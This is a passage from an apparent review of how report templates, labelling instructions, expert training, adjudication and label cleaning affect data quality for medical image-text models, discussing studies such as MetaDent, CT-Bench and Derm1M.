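| Chest radiographs, patient upright | 28.1 | 28.1 | 0% |
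| Divisions that kept free text, overall | 31.6 | 33.0 | +4.4% |

The later year for neuroradiology is 2018, before it introduced its first templates. The free-text divisions didn't become more uniform, so a hospital-wide trend is unlikely to explain the change. Templates with menus, such as the one for leg arteries, reduced the spread by about 53%, compared with 25% for templates that fixed only the layout.

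The results for chest imaging were much less consistent. The template made no measurable difference to reports on upright chest radiographs, and the small change for chest CT could be due to chance. The overall figure of 27.4% is close to the plain average across the 21 report types, so rare examinations seem to count about as much as common ones.

The exact percentages are also less certain than they look. Maps of this kind keep similar texts close together but distort other distances. The 2019 lymph node ultrasound reports had a spread of 10.6 when mapped with the 2014 reports but 23.8 when mapped with the 2018 reports. Some templates also included prefilled normal findings, which make reports more alike even if radiologists' own wording doesn't change.

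Reports on different examination types became easier to tell apart, and the average distance between them on the map doubled. This may help software sort reports, but it could also let a contrastive model match many reports to images by scan type alone, without learning much about disease.

Vosshenrich and colleagues didn't check whether the reports were correct. An earlier study from the same department, *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining* (2020), tracked the changes made in proofreading 78,625 reports. The four words changed most often were "right", "left", "one" and "none". A radiologist can also choose the wrong side from a menu, and the report will look as uniform as a correct one.

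### Individual style and the type of examination

*Using a Natural Language Processing and Machine Learning Algorithm Program* (2018) examines the habits of individual radiologists in 28,615 reports. Software looked for wordiness, descriptions without an interpretation, unnecessary negative findings and language repeated in different sections. It then counted how often each radiologist's reports were outliers on these measures. The radiologist with the most outliers per report had ten times as many as the radiologist with the fewest.

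The measures were lower in the more structured reports than in those with more free text. However, the more structured reports all described ultrasound examinations for appendicitis, and the others all described single-view chest radiographs. An appendix ultrasound is mostly used to answer one question, while a chest radiograph shows the heart, lungs, bones and any tubes. The ultrasound reports might well have been more uniform even without a template, so the study can't show how much of the difference the template caused.

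A developer wouldn't want to remove all four habits anyway. The doctor who ordered the scan may not need a statement that there is no effusion, but in training data that statement distinguishes an absent effusion from one the radiologist didn't mention.

### Where radiologists look

A template may also affect which parts of the image a radiologist examines. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tracked the eye movements of two medical students and six radiology residents in Aachen. Each read the same 35 bedside chest radiographs in three sessions at least two weeks apart. They typed free text in the first session, filled in a template with menus in the second, and in the third corrected a template already filled in by an AI model.

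| | Free text | Template | Template filled in by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with six experts (weighted kappa) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Seconds per radiograph | 88 | 37 | 25 |
| Seconds looking at the report | 11.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Seconds looking at the radiograph | 18.2 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The last two rows count only the time when the eyes were still. With the template, readers spent less time on both the report and the image, though the drop for the image wasn't statistically significant. The image's share of this time rose from about 61% to 70%.

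Maps of where the readers looked suggest a disadvantage of both templates. Readers concentrated on the central and lower lungs, where the listed findings usually appear, and tended to pay less attention to the tops of the lungs and to structures outside the heart and lungs. Khoobi and colleagues don't report a statistical test of this pattern.

If the pattern is real, a template can cause omissions before the radiologist starts to write. The accuracy scores couldn't reflect these omissions because they covered only the findings on the template. Unlike the template the hospital uses in practice, the study's version had no field for pneumothorax, bones or soft tissue, which probably explains some of the time saved. All participants also did the sessions in the same order, so practice may have made them faster.

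Khoobi and colleagues cite an earlier pilot study of five brain MRI cases in which templates had the opposite effect, slowing radiologists down and drawing their attention from the image to the report. Those radiologists dictated their free-text reports, so they could keep looking at the scan as they spoke, whereas the readers in Aachen had to type theirs. A template's effect on gaze may therefore depend on whether it replaces dictation or typing.

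The AI suggestions improved accuracy, but a model trained on reports written with them would partly be learning from an earlier model's output, including any mistakes the radiologists didn't correct.

### Objections to templates

The best-controlled experiment on templates found that they made reports worse. In *Cohort study of structured reporting compared with conventional dictation* (2009), Johnson, Chen and colleagues had 34 radiology residents dictate free-text reports on the same 25 brain MRI cases. Four months later, 16 of them dictated the cases again, while the other 18 reported them using a system that built sentences from the options they clicked. A neuroradiologist graded the reports.

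| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, second round | Completeness, first round | Completeness, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated both times | 91.4 | 92.4 | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Switched to the structured system | 91.5 | 88.7 | 68.7 | 54.3 |

The residents complained most often that the system took too long and restricted what they could say. The experiment was the only one in the review by Nobel and colleagues to get the highest grade for strength of evidence.

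Many other studies in the review found that templates made reports more complete. The templates often listed key features of one disease, such as pancreatic cancer or Crohn's disease, and radiologists who used them left out fewer of those features. These studies had weaker designs, and counting the items a template lists favours the template. But a short list for one disease is quite different from a system that builds every sentence from menus, so both results could be right.

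Templates can also lose nuance, because a menu may have no option for an unusual finding or for how two findings are related. A free-text box beside the menu helps, as long as developers keep its contents in the training data. Another solution is to base the template on what radiologists write. *ASTAR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model derived a template from 4,215 reports on fetal brain MRI. Compared with two templates written by experts, this template covered the reports' content better and preserved more of their information. But a template derived from reports is unlikely to have a field for something radiologists habitually leave out.

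Default answers are riskier for training data. In Khoobi and colleagues' template, every finding except heart size defaulted to "none". A radiologist who overlooks an effusion when writing free text leaves it unmentioned, and a developer can treat the finding as unknown. In the template, the same oversight leaves the menu at "none", so the report records that there is no effusion.

One study in the review found that pre-filling templates didn't by itself change the error rate, so defaults may not make radiologists more careless. But when a radiologist overlooks a default that is wrong, it stays in the report as a false statement. A hospital could avoid this by leaving the fields blank and requiring an answer, or by recording which fields the radiologist had touched.

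Readers may also skip parts of a long form. *How does radiology report format impact reading time* finds that readers jumped between sections more with two other formats than with free text. The format didn't appear to affect how long they took or how many questions they answered correctly. Models don't skip fields this way, but some text encoders, such as CLIP's, cut off long inputs, so a long list of normal findings could push the abnormal one out of the training text.

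### Pictures in labelling instructions

Labelling instructions have been tested in a much larger controlled study, though on a simpler task. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had people outline surgical instruments in frames from keyhole surgery videos. The annotators were 156 professionals from four annotation companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw one of three sets of instructions. Each company, and the crowdworkers as a group, annotated 234 frames four times with each set, for a total of 14,040 annotated images.

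The table compares each set with the one above it, using the median change across the companies and the crowdworkers. A severe error means that at least one instrument in the image had a Dice score of 0, usually because the annotator missed it.

| Instructions | Length | Severe errors | Median Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 7 slides, 168 words | – | – |
| Longer text with counterexamples and some rare cases | 10 slides, 446 words | +0.4% | No change |
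| Longer text with pictures | 16 slides, 961 words | −33.9% | +2.2% |

Longer text alone made no clear difference, although professional annotators in a separate survey had expected it to help. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by between 14% and 52% at all four companies and among the crowdworkers. With pictures, the odds of a severe error were 0.37 times those with the short text. The pictures mainly prevented omissions, mostly in difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments. They didn't significantly improve the outline once an annotator had found an instrument.

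The instructions with pictures also had more than twice as many words as the longer text-only instructions, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the pictures. But nearly tripling the words in the previous step had brought no improvement, so the pictures are the likelier cause. The short instructions always came first and those with pictures last. Different people worked with each set, which limits the effect of practice, but colleagues at a company could have talked to each other.

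The type of annotator mattered too. With the short text, the companies' annotations had a median Dice score of 0.93, compared with 0.67 for the crowdworkers'. The paper declares that its first author had worked for understand.ai, the company that sponsored the annotations.

Nearly everyone who saw a surgical instrument in an image would agree that it was there, because its edge is fairly definite, but the smallest visible effusion is harder to define. Showing annotators a picture of one blunted angle that counts as an effusion and another that doesn't would probably make their labels more consistent. But they would all be copying the judgement of whoever chose the pictures, so they would share any bias in it.

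Developers often don't publish their labelling instructions. Rädsch and colleagues checked the tasks in image-analysis competitions registered in 2020 and 2021 with MICCAI, the field's largest international society. The organisers hadn't reported any labelling instructions for 76% of the eligible tasks. Without them, a developer who combines two datasets can't tell whether "effusion" means the same thing in both.

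### Better instructions or more checking

*Quality Assured* (2024), by the same group, tested whether a developer should spend money on checking the labels instead. It used the same task and the same three kinds of instructions, with 57,648 annotations from 924 annotators. At the four companies, 34 experienced workers reviewed the annotations and corrected them where they thought necessary.

The checks made little difference. When the annotators and checkers had either of the longer sets of instructions, checking left the median Dice score unchanged at two companies and raised it by less than 2% at the other two. Most of the severe errors remained. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better without checking than those with poorer instructions did with it.

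The checkers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, which may explain much of this. If the instructions don't cover a rare case, a checker may misunderstand it in the same way as the annotator. Checking did help with some difficult images, such as those with dark, overlapping or partly hidden instruments, so Rädsch and colleagues suggest concentrating checks on such images. They didn't test review by outside medical experts, who could bring knowledge that the instructions lack.

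The two studies aren't fully independent. They use the same surgical images and probably share at least some of their data, since both report 708 crowdworkers. Neither study includes a description-writing task.

### Models trained on the result

The comparisons above measure text, labels or eye movements. None involved training a model to test whether the more standardised data were better for learning.

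Pinto dos Santos, Brodehl and colleagues (2019), in *Structured report data can be used to develop deep learning algorithms*, trained an image classifier on labels from a reporting template. Radiologists had recorded in a menu whether an ankle radiograph showed a fracture, so the researchers didn't need to extract labels from free text. Once set up, the process took less than an hour. The AUC was 0.85, but they tested the model on only 13 images, and the confidence interval ran from 0.63 to 1.

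The study had no model trained on free-text labels for comparison. The template was optional, and radiologists used it for only 157 of 1,186 ankle radiographs. It didn't work with speech recognition, and radiologists couldn't operate the image viewer while filling it in. Fractures appeared in 129 of the 157 cases, which suggests that the radiologists didn't use the template for a typical mix of patients. An optional template may therefore produce consistent data from an unrepresentative group.

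Reports written with templates can also help developers use older, free-text reports. *Deep learning to convert unstructured CT pulmonary angiography reports into structured reports* describes a text model trained on 475 reports from a department that had introduced section headings in 2016. The model learned which heading each sentence belonged under, then sorted the sentences of free-text reports under the same headings. A language model can also fill in the template after the radiologist has finished the report. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* describes classifiers for arm and shoulder radiographs that were trained on labels produced this way.

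*AURAD* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison. It describes a model that generates radiographs from text, and compares versions trained on template-style descriptions with versions trained on free-form rewrites of them. The results were close, with a slight overall advantage for the templates. The stage that turns text into an outline of the disease was more sensitive to free-form wording, which the paper attributes partly to limited data. But because the free-form texts were rewrites, they lacked the omissions and personal habits found in real reports.

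A search found no study that trained one vision-language model on template-based reports and another on free-text reports for the same kind of examination. Basel's archive could support such a test because it has several years of both kinds of report for bedside chest radiographs. The template made the text of those reports more uniform.

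## Accounts of datasets built with expert training and repeated review

Written instructions don't cover every case, and Rädsch and colleagues found that checkers who used the same instructions as the annotators corrected few of the annotators' severe errors. Some builders of recent datasets therefore combine a protocol with continuing expert work. They train the annotators, discuss hard cases and have several people review each description. Their accounts have no comparison group, so they can show that such a process is feasible and how closely the annotators agreed at the end, but not how much any one step contributed.

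### Model drafts corrected by people

*CT-Bench* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is based on DeepLesion, a collection of CT images that marks each lesion with a box but has no descriptions. Its descriptions and lesion sizes come from the original radiology reports, and it contains 20,335 lesions from 7,795 CT studies.

Many sentences in the reports referred to several lesions at once, so the annotators had to work out which words described which lesion. Zhu and colleagues give "foci" and "focal lesion" as one pair of terms that needed standardising, and "enlarged" and "largest" as another. Swapping "enlarged" and "largest" could change the finding, because an enlarged lymph node is bigger than normal, while the largest of several nodes may be a normal size.

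The annotators began by annotating, discussing and revising 200 cases together. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-4 on the results and had it draft annotations for new cases in three rounds of 100. The annotators corrected the drafts in each round, and GPT-4 was trained further on their corrections. It then drafted annotations for all the remaining cases. Two annotators reviewed these drafts, and a medical expert verified them.

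Zhu and colleagues report that accuracy improved with each cycle, but the paper's main text gives no error rates by cycle, and the statistics are in an appendix. Even a falling error rate would be hard to interpret, because GPT-4 may have become better at describing lesions or the annotators may have become more willing to accept its drafts. Having the annotators describe some cases without seeing a draft would help to distinguish between these explanations.

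Annotators with medical degrees were more accurate than those with non-medical PhDs, but the main text gives no figures for this. The paper credits six of its authors with annotation and doesn't say which had medical degrees. In such a small group, one or two people could account for the difference.

Early decisions also matter more in this kind of process. If the annotators agreed in the first 200 cases to leave out the lung segment, GPT-4 would learn to omit it from thousands of later drafts. Reviewers would probably catch a wrong lobe, but they would have little reason to question a convention they had helped to set.

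Zhu and colleagues also trained models on the finished descriptions. Training raised the contrastive model BiomedCLIP's accuracy on their multiple-choice questions from 41% to 62% when the images showed a box around the lesion. For RadFM, which generates text, the share of single words in common with the reference rose from 0.08 to 0.24. After training, however, RadFM scored zero on every multiple-choice task, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to its forgetting earlier skills. The gains show that the data are useful, but no model was trained on the uncorrected descriptions, so it is unclear whether the corrections made the difference.

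Two senior radiologists and a junior doctor also answered 100 of the questions. The senior radiologists averaged about 80% and the junior doctor 58%, which suggests that an experienced reader can usually match the descriptions to the images. However, all but one type of question had only 5 or 10 examples with the box and as many without it, and the remaining type had 10 examples, all with boxes. When choosing a description for a set of nine slices, both senior radiologists did worse with the box than without it, probably by chance.

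### Two dentists and their teacher

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) spent more time preparing their annotators for *MetaDent*. They collected 60,669 dental photographs, most of them from the web, and had two dentists with seven and four years of clinical experience describe 2,588 of them. Before starting, the two trained for a month with a senior dentist, who had ten years' experience and corrected their trial annotations.

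The dentists used a format between a template and free text. They wrote a short summary of each image, then listed the abnormalities in their own words and drew a rough outline around each one. This preserves details that a menu would lose, such as a chip in the porcelain of a crown or metal showing at its edge. They used cautious wording when an image was inconclusive, and they flagged 138 of the 6,452 findings as uncertain because they had very little confidence in them. All three dentists discussed difficult cases, and the two annotators later checked each other's work.

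Li, Deng and colleagues calculated a kappa of 0.83 on 100 randomly chosen images that both dentists had annotated independently. This is high, but it only measures agreement on yes-or-no answers for 18 categories, which a language model extracted from each dentist's text. If one dentist described a chalky white spot and the other a stain on a different tooth, both texts would count as "tooth discoloration" and the dentists would appear to agree.

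Combining the categories can also raise kappa. Suppose, as an extreme example, that two annotators mark one category on 90% of images and another on 10%, choosing the images at random. Within each category they agree 82% of the time, as often as chance predicts, so kappa is 0. Combining the two categories means each annotator says yes half the time, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa becomes (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. Yet the annotators know only which category is common, not which images belong in it. The effect in MetaDent is probably much smaller, but a separate kappa for each category would show which findings the dentists agreed on.

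The paper gives no agreement figure from before the month of training, so it's unclear how much the training helped. If agreement rose, it could be because the dentists learned to see more, or because they adopted their teacher's cut-offs, such as how red gums must be to count as inflamed. The senior dentist also took part in the discussions of hard cases, so those discussions might not reveal a poor cut-off.

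A second pair of dentists, trained by someone else at another hospital, would be a good test of the training. If the dentists within each pair agreed but the two pairs disagreed with each other, the training would mostly have passed on the teachers' habits. MetaDent's photographs come from many places, but two people with the same teacher wrote the descriptions. Adding more photographs would make the images more varied but would not widen the annotator pool.

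### When silence means normal

The MetaDent annotators had to list every abnormality they saw, so a finding they didn't mention is more likely to be absent than one missing from a routine radiology report. Li, Deng and colleagues relied on this when they used a language model to turn the descriptions into questions and captions. They told the model to assume that the part of the mouth a description covered was normal except for the findings it mentioned.

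Any omission then becomes a false statement. In one of their examples, an annotator had missed some calculus (hardened plaque), and the language model generated a question about whether calculus was visible, with the answer "No". Reviewers checked 5,176 of the 18,416 question-answer pairs and found errors of various kinds in 301 (5.8%). At the same rate, the unchecked pairs would contain about 770 more. The true number could be higher, because a reviewer who misses the same things as the annotators would accept some wrong answers.

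### A shared vocabulary for text from many sources

Wermelinger and colleagues left the skin collection Derm1M out of their study because its captions were so repetitive. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2025) had four dermatologists organise its vocabulary by arranging 128 skin conditions into an ontology, a tree that runs from broad groups to specific diseases. A language model then added more conditions over five rounds, and people checked and adjusted its work between rounds. The final tree has 371 conditions. Another 19 remained unplaced because the model's placement of them was uncertain.

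The text comes from YouTube videos, journal articles, online forums, teaching materials and existing datasets. Software finds the disease named in a caption, looks it up in the disease tree and writes a standard sentence. For example, a photograph of folliculitis (inflamed hair follicles) gets a sentence with the terms "inflammatory, infectious, bacterial, folliculitis". A second sentence lists visible features from a set of 130 terms. The software adds both sentences to the original caption and also uses them as separate captions. The collection's 1,029,761 image-text pairs therefore come from about 404,000 images.

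The tree makes relationships between diseases explicit, much as Gao and colleagues suggested for radiology findings. A model can learn that two bacterial infections are related even if their captions share no words. But every photograph of folliculitis gets the same sentence about the disease, which probably explains part of the repetition.

When nobody is speaking during part of a video, the software pairs the image with text from an earlier frame. To avoid describing the wrong image, Yan and colleagues removed image-specific details from the text and kept only general descriptions. This prevents some false statements, but the captions lose some of the original detail.

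The standard vocabulary isn't fully consistent either. Software matched disease names to the standard list when their similarity score was above 0.7, and a language model merged synonyms. Yet the list published with *Derm1M* has separate entries for "sweet syndrome" and "sweet's syndrome", and for "kaposi sarcoma" and "kaposi's sarcoma of skin". A final check by a dermatologist would probably have caught these. Checking the diagnosis behind each caption would take far more work, and if a forum post names the wrong disease, mapping that name to the ontology only puts the mistake in standard terms.

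Yan and colleagues' best model identified skin diseases with an average accuracy of 58.8% on four test collections, compared with 44.1% for BiomedCLIP. But only about 20,000 of BiomedCLIP's 15 million training pairs are of skin, so the gain may have come mostly from more relevant images. Yan and colleagues compared different training methods, but they did not compare training on the same images with and without the ontology sentences.

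### Settling disagreements

Adjudication, a set procedure for resolving disagreements, can take several forms. The MetaDent dentists discussed hard cases. Discussion lets one person point out something the others missed, though junior annotators may defer to the person who trained them. In CT-Bench, a medical expert made the final decision. This is quicker, but the finished text reflects that expert's habits. A developer can also collect more independent opinions until one answer has the most support, which avoids deference but keeps any bias that the whole pool shares.

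Adjudicating text is harder than adjudicating labels, because two descriptions can differ without either being wrong. One dentist may write "plaque" and another "calculus" for the same tooth. Li, Deng and colleagues put both in one category because photographs don't always show the difference. This settles the disagreement without guesswork, but loses the distinction in photographs that do show it. If the developer keeps both original descriptions, a later user can apply a different rule.

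Dataset builders have some incentive to publish only the agreed version. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people who had built datasets of images, language or both. Some wanted to preserve disagreement on subjective tasks but expected that reviewers of their papers might see low agreement as a sign of poor data.

### Which cases to relabel

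A developer who can't afford to review every case has to choose some. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a model on the existing labels and use its predictions to rank the cases:

score = −Σ l(c) log p(c) + Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here l(c) is the share of a case's existing labels that chose class c, and p(c) is the model's probability for that class. The first term is large when the model disagrees with the label. The second term is negative and lowers the score when the model is unsure, because an ambiguous case may need several opinions and still have no clear answer. The scores below are for three invented radiographs that an annotator has labelled "no opacity".

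| Model's probability of an opacity | Disagreement with the label | Model's uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Annotators review the highest-scoring case first and keep adding labels until one answer is ahead. A yes-or-no label needs at most two new annotators. If the first agrees with the existing label, the review stops. Otherwise, the second breaks the tie. The label therefore changes only if both reject it. If each is right with probability r, independently of the other, the review corrects a wrong label with probability r² and overturns a correct one with probability (1 − r)².

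| Chance that a new annotator is right | Wrong labels corrected | Correct labels overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 0.25% |
| 60% | 36% | 16% |
| 20% | 4% | 64% |

In the last row, most of the annotator pool gets these cases wrong, perhaps because they all learned to ignore faint effusions. Relabelling then does more harm than good. The ranking has a similar weakness, since a model trained on labels with a shared bias may learn it and give the affected cases a low score. The method is therefore better at finding individual mistakes than findings a whole department leaves out.

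Bernhardt and colleagues tested the method by simulation, drawing each new label from the labels that real annotators had given. One test used 26,600 chest radiographs labelled for pneumonia-like opacities, with 12.7% of the labels wrong at the start. Their basic model needed a third as many new labels as random selection to make 90% of the labels correct. This meant correcting only about a fifth of the errors, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds the rest. Overall, they report that the method was up to four times as effective as random selection.

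In a test of how label review affects training, a classifier trained on 5,000 everyday photographs, 30% of them wrongly labelled, had an accuracy of 64.1%. After a simulated review of about a third of the photographs, accuracy was between 68.4% and 70.9%, depending on which model chose the photographs to review. With all labels correct, it was 73.6%.

Their results also suggest spending part of a small budget on the test set. With 40% of the test labels wrong, one classifier scored 46.5% and another 45.9%. On clean labels, the first scored 65.8% and the second 69.9%, so a developer using the faulty labels would have picked the worse model.

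None of these experiments involved written descriptions. A developer could adapt the idea by having a radiologist check the cases where an image model detects an effusion and the report doesn't mention one. *ActiveLab* (2023) combines relabelling by several annotators with active learning, in which software chooses the most useful cases to label next.

### Finding and paying experts

One person Zhao and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding medical experts to annotate radiology data, even at $75 or $100 an hour. This is a single person's experience, but the cost of expert labelling at such rates explains why dataset builders economise. The most experienced radiologist in the Copenhagen labelling study took 98 seconds per report. At that speed and $100 an hour, having one radiologist label all 227,835 reports in MIMIC-CXR would cost about $620,000, not including any time spent looking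 at images. Three independent readers would cost almost $1.9 million. Relabelling 5% of the reports would cost about $31,000 per reader.

Cost therefore tends to keep the annotator pool small. Li, Deng and colleagues annotated only about 4% of their photographs and say the result is too small for training large specialised models. CT-Bench covers more cases because GPT-4 wrote the drafts, and Derm1M covers far more because no one reviewed its images individually. Experts can cover more images in the same time by working on a vocabulary or a set of drafts, but they then look less closely at each image.

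Zhao and colleagues report that some annotation vendors don't tell dataset builders who their annotators are, and that builders may not be legally allowed to ask about some personal characteristics. A builder may then pay for a large pool of annotators without being able to tell whether it is varied.

### What to record about the annotators

Much of this uncertainty would be easier to resolve if datasets recorded how each description was produced. Identifying annotators by code instead of name would protect their privacy and still let developers see which descriptions the same person wrote.

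| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A code for each writer, reviewer and adjudicator | Testing whether a model has learned one person's habits |
| Specialty, experience, institution, country and who trained them | Judging whether the pool is varied |
| Each person's text from before any discussion | Measuring the original disagreement |
| Any model draft, and the changes people made to it | Seeing whether reviewers mostly accepted the drafts |
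| The instructions, including example images and later changes | Telling whether a term means the same in two datasets |
| The patient history and earlier images the writer saw | Explaining statements that the image alone doesn't support |
| Whether an unmentioned finding counts as normal or unknown | Choosing the right negative examples for training |
| The original language and the method of translation | Tracing translation errors |

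The last row matters for MetaDent, whose dentists wrote in Chinese. In a few cases, the language model that translated their text mistranslated the word for a hook as "lingual frenum", the fold of tissue under the tongue. An English-speaking developer without the Chinese original might think the dentist had made the mistake.

*Multi-Caption Guided Weakly Supervised Disease Localization on Medical Cancer Images* (Shibabaw, Awol and colleagues, 2026) does not fully explain how its captions were produced. The study used 3,430 images from a hospital in Addis Ababa, each with 2 to 10 captions, and trained a model to find the diseased area and learn which captions matter most. The published article states that the captions came from the hospital's clinical and imaging records. It then says that "the manuscript should clearly specify" whether they came from existing reports, were written for the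 study or were edited by experts, but it does not specify which.

The answer affects what the results mean. A report written during routine care might not mention where the tumour is, while a caption written for the study might describe its position precisely. The model's predicted areas overlapped closely with those marked by experts on 100 test images (0.89, where 1 is a perfect match), but one section of the article says a single senior clinician marked these images and another says four radiologists did. The model's ranking of the captions correlated strongly with clinicians' rankings (0.955), but the article doesn't explain how the clinicians produced theirs. If the same people wrote and ranked the captions, the model may partly have learned how those people signal importance in their writing.
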